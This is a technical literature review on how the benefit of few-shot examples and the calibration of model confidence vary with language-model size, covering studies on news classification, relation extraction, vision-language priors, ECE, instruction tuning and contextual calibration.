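On news, the gain from examples fell by 22.6 points between the smallest model and the largest. Almost all of this drop came from zero-shot accuracy, which rose by 22.0 points, while few-shot accuracy fell by 0.5 points, or one test item. Each few-shot score has a 95% interval of about 6 points on either side, so the three models could still differ somewhat in few-shot accuracy.

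Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, found a similar pattern in relation extraction, where the model reads a sentence with two marked names and picks the relation between them, such as a person's birthplace, from a fixed list. They fine-tuned five models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters, either on prompts without examples or on prompts with two, and tested each model in the format it was trained on. Two examples raised F1 by 14 to 21 points for the smallest model and by less than 2 points on average for the 3-billion-parameter models, excluding two runs that failed without examples.

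Their cleanest comparison of sizes is between Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. After training on a mixture of general and literary texts, the smaller model scored 67.8 on the general benchmarks without examples and 81.0 with two, while the larger model scored 79.8 without examples and 79.3 with two. The scores with examples were again about level, and the gain disappeared because the larger model scored higher without them.

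Fine-tuning changed the models' weights, so this is not few-shot classification in the strict sense. Models trained with examples also came to depend on them. When tested without examples, models below a billion parameters averaged 37.3 if they had trained with two examples and 64.7 if they had trained without any. At 3 billion parameters, the scores were 67.9 and 81.7. The study is therefore better evidence about how to fine-tune small models than about how much examples help a model with fixed weights.

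### The random-text control

Ovcharov explains the shrinking gain in Qwen3 differently, arguing that the larger models extract less information from the examples. The evidence comes from the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers with which a model represents the text at each position. Ovcharov took the hidden state at the position where the model chooses a label, and measured how far the examples move it:

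shift = 1 − cos(h_zero-shot, h_few-shot)

The shift is 0 if the two states point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Prompt length alone can move the hidden state, and the few-shot prompts were five to eight times as long as the zero-shot ones, so a large shift doesn't necessarily mean that the examples pushed the model away from the right answer. Ovcharov therefore replaced the examples with random text of the same length and measured the shift again. Subtracting this second shift from the first gives the "content delta", an estimate of how much the content of the examples matters.

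For IBM's Granite 3.1 8B, the shift was 0.610 with examples and 0.087 with random text, so the content delta was 0.523. For Llama 3.3 70B, the shift was 0.319 with examples and 0.252 with random text, so the content delta was only 0.067. Random text reproduced 14% of the shift in Granite and 79% in Llama. Without the random-text control, Llama's shift would look like a strong effect of the examples' content.

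On news, models with a larger content delta tended to gain more from examples. The rank correlation was 0.65 across the ten models with usable answers, and 0.50 without Granite. In the Qwen3 family, both the gain and the content delta fell with size, the latter from 0.219 to 0.168 to 0.139.

However, the content delta may mostly reflect how badly a model did without examples. Its rank correlation with zero-shot accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is −0.83, which is stronger than its correlation with the gain. If a model already favours the right label, examples need not change its state much. A large model could therefore have a small content delta even if it can use examples well.

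The subtraction also separates length from content only roughly. Differences in direction are not additive, and random text may disturb a model in ways that ordinary text of the same length would not. Ovcharov acknowledges that random text differs from real examples in more than content. Examples with shuffled words or wrong labels would be useful further controls.

### Why Llama 3.3 70B did worse with examples

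Llama 3.3 70B was the only model in Ovcharov's study that lost accuracy on both tasks. Its correct answers fell from 119 to 114 on news (58.3% to 55.9%) and from 70 to 68 on court cases. Neither change was statistically significant.

To test whether the examples caused the loss on news, Ovcharov blocked the model's final position from attending to them. Accuracy rose to 59.3%, slightly above the zero-shot score. Ovcharov takes this as causal confirmation that the examples harm the model, but the recovery amounts to only seven items. The examples could also still have affected the answer indirectly, through the words of the test item, which come after the examples and could attend to them.

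Quantisation may also have affected the result, because Ovcharov ran the 70-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights to fit the available hardware, and acknowledges that the study cannot separate the effects of quantisation from those of the model itself. Quantisation doesn't always prevent gains, since a 4-bit Llama model of the same size gained 21 points from nine examples in Pinzuti and colleagues' study of emotional safety. Still, something seems to have lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's score on news. With examples, it scored 21 points less than Nemotron 8B, NVIDIA's adaptation of a much smaller Llama model, which scored 77.0%.

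Dwivedi and Soni report a far larger loss for the same model on 200 English news articles from AG News, a standard dataset with four topics. The table gives macro F1 by number of examples:

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
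| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, first parser | 0.796 | 0.542 | 0.366 | 0.304 | 0.256 | 0.513 |
| Share of outputs the first parser rejected | 20% | 40% | 62% | 75% | 76% | 52% |

With two examples, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.525 to 0.866, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.907 to 0.635. The two closed models changed little. Dwivedi and Soni conclude that size alone does not predict whether examples help, and they describe the 70B model's curve as a new, U-shaped pattern.

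#### The parsing error

The last two rows of the table show how much the measured effect of examples can depend on the parser. The first parser rejected more outputs as the prompt grew, so the 70-billion-parameter model appeared to get steadily worse up to five examples. With the second parser, its score was lowest at two examples, where the loss was 0.27. Dwivedi and Soni write that the parsing error deflated scores by up to 206%, meaning that the corrected score at five examples is 206% higher than the original, which was 67% too low.

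The code printed in the paper can't account for an error of this size, because in practice the two versions differ only on variants of the fourth label, such as "Science & Technology" for "Science/Technology". With five examples, the second parser recovered 74% of the outputs, or 148 articles. If these were all variants of the science label, the model would have labelled at least 148 articles as science when only 51 were, and it could not have scored 0.785.

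The first results must therefore have come from stricter code than the version in the paper, or from different outputs. Dwivedi and Soni collected the data for this model over several days because free requests were limited, so some failed requests may have been saved as empty outputs. Without the raw outputs, it is hard to know whether the second set of scores is free of the problem.

#### The examples in the prompt

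The choice of examples may also explain part of the U shape. With four labels, a prompt with one, two or three examples can't show every label. The instruction still lists all four, but a model may infer from the examples which labels to expect. The low point at two examples and the partial recovery at five, when every label can appear, fit this explanation. But Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini both improved with two examples. The 70-billion-parameter model's F1 for individual labels, averaged over all prompts, also ranges only from 0.72 to 0.78, so the model does not seem to have stopped predicting any label.

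The examples always appeared in order of class, so a prompt with eight of them ended with two from the same class. Zhao and colleagues found that order alone can greatly change a GPT-3 model's accuracy. Each column of the table also comes from a single set of examples, so the columns can differ in the quality of the examples as well as their number. That could explain why Llama 4 Scout's scores rise and fall from column to column. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that different examples may send the text through different parts of this mixture-of-experts model, but they did not test this.

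The second collapse of Llama 3.1 8B, at eight examples, is more likely to have come from an unlucky set or order of examples than from a prompt that exceeded the model's capacity, which is the cause they give. The model can take in 128,000 tokens, and eight news items use a tiny fraction of that. In Krishna Kumar's tests, the same model did well on film reviews with eight correctly labelled examples.

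They explain the U shape by saying that a few examples lead the 70-billion-parameter model to reason about them at length, and that more examples make it answer briefly again. But the output limit of 20 tokens left almost no room for written reasoning.

#### The size of the effect

Dwivedi and Soni report that two examples improve Llama 3.1 8B by a Cohen's d of 10.98, where anything above 1.2 conventionally counts as very large. Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the individual items. If each article counts as right or wrong, and F1 stands in for accuracy, the standard deviation is about 0.50 without examples and 0.34 with two, or 0.43 pooled. Dividing the F1 gain of 0.341 by 0.43 gives a d of about 0.8.

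The paper attributes the extreme value of d to near-zero variation in the zero-shot results. But when a model is right about half the time, its scores on individual items vary nearly as much as they can. The calculation probably used the standard error of the whole score instead of the standard deviation across items, which makes the divisor smaller by a factor of √200. Multiplying 0.8 by √200 gives 11.3, close to the reported figure. The improvement is still large and well beyond sampling error, but a d calculated this way grows as test items are added.

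### Prompts with many examples

Examples can also stop helping when there are too many. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, gave seven instruction-tuned models up to 160 examples. The models classified software requirements, first as functional (what the software should do) or non-functional (how well it should do it, for instance how securely). The examples covered the classes evenly, and the main tests used those whose distinctive words overlapped most with the new requirement's.

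On PURE, the larger of the two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with roughly 5 to 20 examples and declined gradually with more. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters in total, levelled off without declining. Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start, while Mistral 7B kept improving.

Size made a clearer difference on a harder, 12-label version of the task from the other dataset, PROMISE. The scores of Gemma and the two Llama models fell sharply as the number of examples grew, and Llama 3.2 3B began giving several labels to a single requirement. The two GPT models' scores did not fall significantly, and DeepSeek-V3's improved noticeably between 120 and 160 examples.

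Tang and colleagues report results that don't support a fixed size threshold for making good use of examples, although they suggest there may be a threshold at about 8 billion parameters. Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, kept improving on PURE, and Gemma, with 4 billion, matched GPT-4o's F1 of 0.93 on the two-label version of PROMISE. With its best number of examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.95 on the same task, the same as DeepSeek-V3.

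The results fit better with the idea that large models tolerate long prompts, which Milios and colleagues also found on tasks with many labels. As in that study, the decline may come from less relevant examples as well as from longer prompts. A test that varied the similarity of the examples but not their number would separate the two causes.

How the gain appears to change with size can depend on how well the models handle long prompts. Smaller models may gain more from five examples, but with 160 the larger models may seem to gain more only because the smaller ones have begun to fail on such long prompts.

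### Images that contradict what the model expects

The strongest recent evidence that gains grow with size comes from models that take images as well as text. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* tested such models on identifying the number of an animal's legs, its colour, the shape of a traffic sign, the direction an object faced, or the position of one object relative to another. About half of the images were ordinary, and the researchers edited the rest to contradict what a model would expect, for instance by giving a peacock three legs. A model that recognises the peacock and answers from memory, without counting its legs, gets the ordinary image right and the edited one wrong.

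The examples were other images with correct answers, balanced across the labels and, where possible, between ordinary and edited images. The researchers drew ten sets of examples for each condition and gave the same sets to every model. The table averages accuracy over the five tasks, calculated from the published scores, without examples and with 16:

| Family | Smaller model | Zero-shot | Gain | Larger model | Zero-shot | Gain |
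|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B | 41.6 | −8.6 | 32B | 61.3 | 2.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 4B | 62.3 | 0.1 | 38B | 66.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 4B | 66.0 | 3.7 | 32B | 69.6 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 4 | E4B | 57.8 | −0.8 | 31B | 74.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4B | 48.5 | −10.3 | 27B | 58.2 | 19.5 |

In every family, the larger model started with a higher score and still gained more from examples. It also gained more in 22 of the 25 single-task comparisons. The paper's summary table lists even larger gains for three of the larger models, up to 30.3 points for Qwen3.5, but these don't match the paper's scores for the separate tasks. For Qwen3-VL, the paper also reports gains, which average 2.8 points at 8 billion parameters and 13.3 points at 235 billion.

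Some of the difference comes from small models that did much worse with examples than without them. On a simpler test, counting circles, Qwen3.5 4B fell from 95.0% without examples to 23.3% with 16. The researchers suggest that prompt length may be a cause, since prompts with 16 or 32 images can exceed 100,000 tokens. They also counted any answer without curly brackets as wrong, so a model that stopped following the format would score badly even if it read the images correctly. This makes Qwen3-VL the most informative family, because its 4-billion-parameter model improved on all five tasks. On average, its 8-billion model gained slightly less than the 4-billion model, but its 32-billion and 235-billion models gained much more.

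Accuracy rose mainly on the edited images. With 16 examples, it rose on these by 15.1 points at 32 billion parameters and by 27.2 at 235 billion. On ordinary images, it fell by 1.6 points at 32 billion and rose by 2.9 at 235 billion. If the examples had only taught the models how to answer, accuracy should have risen on both kinds of image. The 32-billion model also did worse than zero-shot when the researchers replaced the images in the examples with blank ones, so the extra text and the answer format can't explain its improvement.

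A further experiment supports the idea that learned expectations about the animal caused many of the errors. When the researchers stopped the 32-billion-parameter model from using the parts of the image that identified the animal, its accuracy at counting legs without examples rose from 32.1% to 46.3%. Blocking the same number of other image parts lowered it to 28.2%. Sixteen examples raised accuracy to 54.4%, so the model could often count the legs but had been relying on those expectations.

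The larger models also relied more on the pairing of images with answers. After 32 examples with shuffled answers, the 235-billion-parameter model's accuracy on simple images fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while the 2-billion-parameter model's barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%. This agrees with earlier experiments on text, in which larger models learned more from the labels in the prompt.

### Ceiling, instruction tuning and familiarity

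A ceiling on accuracy explains only some of these results. On AG News, fine-tuned models reach about 94%, so a model that starts at 0.91 has little to gain, but a ceiling cannot explain a fall to 0.64. In the Qwen3 comparison, the largest model, at 32 billion parameters, got 42% of the news texts wrong without examples. Examples removed 35% of its errors, compared with 58% at 8 and 14 billion parameters, so it gained less even relative to the errors it had left to correct. The real limit may be well below 100%, since no model in that study exceeded 77%. In the image study, a ceiling would have limited the larger models' gains more, yet they gained more than the smaller ones.

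Instruction tuning could explain the difference between the older sweeps, which used base models, and the newer text studies, which used tuned ones, but the two groups also differ in their training data, tasks and prompts. The image models were also instruction-tuned, and their gains grew with size, so tuning doesn't always make the gain shrink. Measuring the effect of tuning would require comparing base and tuned versions of the same models at several sizes on the same classification tasks, which none of these studies does.

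The closest evidence is on mathematics and medical calculation. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) concludes that base models depend less on examples than tuned models because base models do better without them. One would expect the opposite if base models needed examples to understand the task. But the paper counted a problem as solved if at least one of 20 attempts succeeded, which hides many failures to follow the format. Worked examples also lowered five of the ten base-model scores in the paper's table. On medical calculation, examples raised the scores of the Qwen3 base models by 9 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 20 points at 8 billion and 9 points at 14 billion, with no steady trend.

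Familiarity with the task fits more of the results. Examples add little when the instruction and the model's training already lead to the right answer, and larger models reach this point on more tasks. On Ukrainian news, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had partly reached this point without examples. On the edited images, however, what the model has learned leads to the wrong answer, whatever the model's size. Examples can correct this, and larger models seem better able to use them. The gain from examples can therefore shrink with size on one task and grow on another.

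Tang and colleagues' results with new labels also fit. The original labels in PROMISE followed an older software standard, and GPT-4o scored 76% with them. After the researchers relabelled the data to match the current standard, GPT-4o scored 90.5%, and all seven models did best with fewer examples than before. The researchers suggest that the new labels agree better with what the models learned in training. But the relabelling also cut the number of labels from 12 to 9, which would by itself make the task easier.

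Examples help with an unfamiliar task only if they contain what the model lacks. Predicting the outcomes of Ukrainian court cases is an unfamiliar task, yet examples raised accuracy by an average of only 3.4 points, compared with 24 on news. Ovcharov cut each example to 300 characters from decisions that typically run from 5,000 to 30,000, so many of the examples probably left out the facts that decided the case.

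## How well confidence matches accuracy as models grow

Someone who sorts thousands of messages with a language model may want to check the doubtful cases by hand. This works only if the model's confidence helps predict which of its answers are right. In 2022, researchers reported that confidence becomes more reliable as models grow. Later studies found the same trend for some kinds of model and some measures of confidence, but no trend for others.

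### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions by confidence into groups, usually ten, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in group m and N is the total. Take an invented model that makes ten predictions in two groups:

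| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each group has half of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the first group, the four right answers add 0.1² each and the wrong one adds 0.9², for a total of 0.85. In the second group, the two right answers add 0.4² each and the three wrong ones add 0.6² each, for a total of 1.40. The sum over all ten answers is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Lower is better for both measures.

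A second model might also get six of the ten right but give every prediction a confidence of 0.6. Its ECE would be a perfect 0, but its confidence can't help find the errors because it is the same for every prediction. Its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's. A low ECE is therefore not enough for someone deciding which answers to check, or for a method that selects examples by confidence, as in the PaLM study.

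ECE also depends on the grouping and on the size of the test. In a small group, accuracy differs from its true rate by chance, and ECE includes every such deviation as error. A perfectly calibrated model whose true accuracy is 70% in every group would still have an ECE of roughly 0.15 on a test of 56 items, the size of CB, spread evenly over ten groups.

### Three sources of confidence

Researchers obtain a model's confidence in three main ways:

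- Label probability is the probability that the model assigns to its chosen label, usually rescaled so that the labels sum to one.
- With repeated sampling, the model answers the same prompt many times, and confidence is the share of answers that agree. With 50 samples, this share has a standard error of up to 7 points.
- Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes when the prompt asks how sure it is. It works with any text interface, including services that hide the probabilities.

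When a label is a single token, repeated sampling only estimates the label probability and takes much more compute than reading it directly. Sampling becomes useful when the same answer can take many forms, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". A model's stated confidence is generated text, so it may not match either the label probability or the sampling frequency.

### Early evidence from multiple-choice questions

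In the best-known early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench. The prompt listed the options with letters, and confidence was the probability of the chosen letter. To calculate ECE, they sorted the predictions into ten equal-sized groups. In almost all cases, ECE fell as the models grew, and it was lower with five examples than with none. Kadavath and colleagues note that the BIG-bench collaboration had found earlier in 2022 that calibration improves with size across a wide range of models.

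Higher accuracy does not fully explain the improvement in calibration, since there was no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE across the BIG-bench tasks. The largest models were also well calibrated on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were difficult for them.

The question format mattered a great deal, though. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell and calibration became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose this option too rarely, and giving it 20 examples did not fix the problem. HELM's calibration results also varied by task.

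### Few-shot classification with LLaMA

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, tested few-shot classification directly. They gave LLaMA base models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters up to eight examples on four familiar tasks: AG News, CB, RTE and SST-2. They drew new examples for each test item and ran every experiment ten times. The averages here are calculated from their published scores:

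| Number of examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy, 7B | 49.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% | 76.0% | 80.4% |
| Mean accuracy, 13B | 55.2% | 75.8% | 77.1% | 76.8% | 81.8% |
| Mean accuracy, 30B | 53.7% | 80.0% | 82.3% | 83.7% | 84.2% |
| Mean ECE, 7B | 0.077 | 0.135 | 0.157 | 0.122 | 0.105 |
| Mean ECE, 13B | 0.054 | 0.145 | 0.127 | 0.122 | 0.091 |
| Mean ECE, 30B | 0.109 | 0.142 | 0.116 | 0.100 | 0.092 |
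| SST-2 ECE, 7B | 0.038 | 0.142 | 0.132 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| SST-2 ECE, 13B | 0.051 | 0.134 | 0.108 | 0.073 | 0.053 |
| SST-2 ECE, 30B | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.139 | 0.112 | 0.080 |

With one or more examples, mean accuracy nearly always rose with size, but ECE did not fall steadily. With eight examples, ECE fell slightly from 7 to 13 billion parameters and then stayed level. The highest values, up to 0.312, are on CB, and its small test set probably inflates them. Without CB, the mean ECEs with eight examples are 0.068, 0.049 and 0.062 from the smallest model to the largest, so the largest model is still no better calibrated than the middle one.

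As the number of examples grew, ECE first rose and then fell at every model size. The low starting values do not mean that the models' confidence was useful. Without examples, the 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of only 0.038 on SST-2, but its accuracy was 48.3%, no better than guessing. A model that guesses and gives two labels equal probability is well calibrated, like the invented model whose confidence was always 0.6. One example raised accuracy to 79.9%, but the label probabilities did not rise as much.

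The later fall in ECE seems to depend on seeing different examples. With eight different examples, the 7-billion-parameter model had 95.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.064 on SST-2, compared with 82.0% and 0.111 when one example was repeated eight times.

On SST-2, the largest model had a higher ECE than the smallest at every number of examples. The difference appears to reflect underconfidence, meaning that the model was right more often than its probabilities implied. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the share of answers that are wrong. With one example, the 30-billion-parameter model was wrong on 7.0% of the reviews and had an ECE of 0.163, so at least 0.093 of its ECE must come from underconfidence. Underconfidence creates extra work for someone checking doubtful cases, but it hides fewer errors than overconfidence does.

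The exact values should be read with some caution. Another table in the same paper gives the largest model an ECE of 0.287 on SST-2 with eight examples, instead of 0.080, and the main text reverses the size trend on this task. Both 0.080 and 0.287 are above the smallest model's 0.064, so the largest model is less well calibrated than the smallest in either case.

In the paper's tests of question answering with written reasoning, larger models were also sometimes clearly worse calibrated. On OpenBookQA with four examples, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 58.0% to 64.8% across the three sizes, while ECE rose from 0.130 to 0.191 to 0.206. The two larger models gave nearly all their predictions, including many wrong ones, a confidence above 0.8.

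### Base models and the meaning of answers

A much larger study, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, November 2025), found no effect of size on the calibration of base models. It included more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of trivia and factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Every prompt contained five examples. The model answered each question 50 times, and a second model grouped answers with the same meaning. Confidence was the share of answers in the largest group.

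Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, including those with less than a billion parameters. One exception was a model with 0.5 billion parameters that answered mathematics problems in full sentences. Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, because developers often don't publish training details. They found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among the base models that gave direct answers.

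Their explanation starts from how base models learn. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of its favoured answers would improve its predictions of the training text. Training should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. This argument doesn't depend on model size. A small model gives more wrong answers, but it can still learn to spread its probability over several answers on questions it tends to get wrong.

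Written reasoning does not meet the condition, because the model cannot predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem. Base models that reasoned in writing were poorly calibrated and underconfident on mathematics. The most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right, even when well under 100% of the samples gave it.

Base LLaMA models are not well calibrated in few-shot classification on SST-2, even though single-token labels should easily satisfy the condition for good calibration. This may be because the theory assumes prompts similar to the training text, and a short list of randomly drawn, labeled reviews may not be similar enough. Multiple-choice prompts may cause a related problem for small models, which often handle answer letters badly. That could explain why Kadavath and colleagues saw a benefit from size that disappears when models answer in their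 own words.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning makes models more accurate but usually less well calibrated, though the loss of calibration appears to be smaller in larger models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU questions, without examples in the prompt. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.062 to 0.193.

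| ECE on MMLU | Base, smaller | Base, larger | Tuned, smaller | Tuned, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 0.066 | 0.057 | 0.118 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3 (4B, 30B) | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.113 |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 27B) | 0.062 | 0.103 | 0.384 | 0.223 |

Among the base models, size made little difference to calibration in two families, and in the third, Gemma, the larger model was less well calibrated. In all three families, the larger tuned model had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the smaller one. Tuning raised ECE by an average of 0.19 in the smaller models and 0.07 in the larger ones. So a study of tuned models can find that calibration improves with size even if their base versions show no such trend.

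The test probably had only 285 questions, five for each of the 57 subjects, since 15 of the 18 published accuracies are multiples of 1/285. Differences of 0.01 between base models could therefore easily be noise, but most of the effects of tuning are much larger. The ECEs include the probabilities of all four answer options, so they are not directly comparable with the LLaMA figures.

The tuned models in the table received the question as plain text. Adding the chat template, which separates the user's messages from the model's, raised the average ECE by another 0.027. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also placed the same answers in either the user's message or the model's own, and asked the model whether they were true. The probability of "true" averaged 16 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The effect on ECE showed no consistent trend with model size.

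In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) also found that tuning harms calibration. They tested base and tuned models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on question answering, with two examples in the prompt.

How much tuning damages calibration depends partly on the method. When Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, the version trained only to imitate good answers was better calibrated than the one further trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models trained on human feedback looked very overconfident, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. With two options, this temperature divides the log-odds by 2.5, so a confidence of 0.95 becomes about 0.76.

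Evidence from few-shot classification is more limited and less consistent. Zhang and colleagues found that, with eight examples on AG News, the chat version of Llama 2 7B had an ECE of 0.127, against 0.053 for the base version. On CB, the chat version did better, at 0.170 against 0.222. They compared these two versions at only one size. A single temperature also helped little here, lowering the base model's average ECE on SST-2 from 0.099 to 0.087. A more flexible correction, fitted to labelled data grouped by confidence, lowered it to 0.010.

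### Stated confidence

When models state their confidence as a number, larger ones can appear better calibrated simply because they are right more often. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for an answer letter and a whole-number confidence score. The median confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tasks, with little change across sizes. The Qwen2.5 results are typical:

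| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, accuracy | 33.7% | 66.5% | 75.0% | 87.9% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge, ECE | 0.497 | 0.210 | 0.229 | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| TruthfulQA, accuracy | 22.4% | 42.9% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 78.5% |
| TruthfulQA, ECE | 0.631 | 0.412 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.129 |

If a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every answer, its ECE is the absolute difference between 0.9 and its accuracy. Raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore lowers the ECE from 0.4 to 0.1, even though the model's confidence has not changed. At an accuracy of 0.97, the ECE would be 0.07 and the model would be underconfident.

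The measured values follow this pattern closely. If a model is overconfident throughout, its accuracy plus its ECE equals its average confidence. On TruthfulQA, this sum stays between 0.84 and 0.98 for all five Qwen2.5 models, while accuracy rises by 56 points. ECE increases only once in the table, from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge. This also fits the pattern, because the sum rises from 0.88 to 0.98 as confidence increases more than accuracy.

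If a model reports nearly the same confidence for every answer, that confidence cannot help a user find errors. Shen measured how often a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one, where chance is 0.5. The results for the eleven models on both tasks ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly but scored 0.509 on this measure.

Rescaling and shifting the log-odds, using a correction fitted on 200 labelled questions, cut the smallest Qwen2.5 model's ECE on ARC-Challenge from 0.497 to 0.022. But the corrected confidence is mostly close to the model's average accuracy, so it barely helps users distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Shen also tested whether the corrected confidence could keep the error rate below 20% by passing uncertain cases to a person. It could do so with a statistical guarantee for only three of the 22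 combinations of model and task, all with Qwen2.5 models of 7 or 14 billion parameters.

The conclusions about size thus depend on the type of model and the source of confidence. They also rest mostly on question answering:

| Study | Models | Task | Examples | Confidence | ECE as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Base, 0.8B to 52B | Multiple-choice questions | 0 and 5 | Letter probability | Falls |
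| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | Base, 7B to 30B | Few-shot classification | 0 to 8 | Label probability | No steady fall |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Base, 0.5B to 72B | Open-ended questions | 5 | Repeated sampling | No trend |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Base, 4B to 70B | Multiple-choice questions | 0 | Letter probability | No consistent trend |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Tuned, 4B to 70B | Multiple-choice questions | 0 | Letter probability | Falls |
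| Shen | Tuned, 0.5B to 14B | Multiple-choice questions | None mentioned | Stated number | Falls as accuracy rises |

Only one size comparison in the table uses few-shot classification. It dates from 2023 and covers a fourfold range of model sizes, up to 30 billion parameters. Applying the other results to few-shot classification with current large models is therefore an extrapolation.

### Contextual calibration

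Contextual calibration removes a model's bias towards certain labels to raise accuracy. Zhao and colleagues named it by analogy with zeroing a scale before use, and they state that it is distinct from matching confidence to accuracy.

GPT-3 is biased towards labels that are frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt and words that are common in its training text. With three positive examples followed by one negative, the model with 2.7 billion parameters labelled nearly 90% of reviews as negative, so position can outweigh frequency. On a task with 14 topics of equal size, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

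The correction works as follows:

1. Keep the prompt and its examples, but replace the new input with text that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Record the rescaled label probabilities. In one of the paper's prompts, "N/A" came out as 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative, although it should be 50% each.
3. For each real input, divide every label's probability by the one recorded for "N/A".
4. Choose the label with the highest result.

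Suppose the model gives a review a 58% probability of being positive and 42% of being negative. Dividing these by its probabilities for an input without content, 61.8% and 38.2%, gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the prediction changes to negative. The model now labels a review positive only if the original positive probability is above 61.8%. In practice, the researchers average the probabilities from three inputs without content. The method needs no labelled data beyond the examples, but the bias has to be measured again whenever the examples, their order or the format changes.

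The published scores cover GPT-3 at 2.7 and 175 billion parameters on six classification tasks, with five random sets of examples. Averaged over the tasks, accuracy was:

| Number of examples | 2.7B | 2.7B, corrected | 175B | 175B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.1% | 51.9% | 45.5% | 62.1% |
| 1 | 39.0% | 53.4% | 67.7% | 74.6% |
| 4 | 46.1% | 60.7% | 67.2% | 76.3% |
| 8 | 50.0% | 63.6% | 71.4% | 77.3% |
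| **Few-shot gain, 4 examples** | 3.1 points | 8.8 points | 21.7 points | 14.2 points |

Without examples, the correction improved the larger model by 16.6 points and the smaller one by 8.9. With four examples, it improved the smaller model by 14.6 points and the larger one by 9.1, although it removed a similar share of the errors in both (27% and 28%).

Correcting for label bias greatly changes how the few-shot gain appears to vary with size. The larger model gained 18.6 points more from four examples than the smaller one without the correction, but only 5.4 points more with it. More than two thirds of the larger model's advantage therefore came from label bias, which lowered its zero-shot accuracy and the smaller model's few-shot accuracy. A weak zero-shot score also inflated the largest model's gain on BoolQ. The larger model still gained more after the correction, but two models are too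 few to establish a trend.

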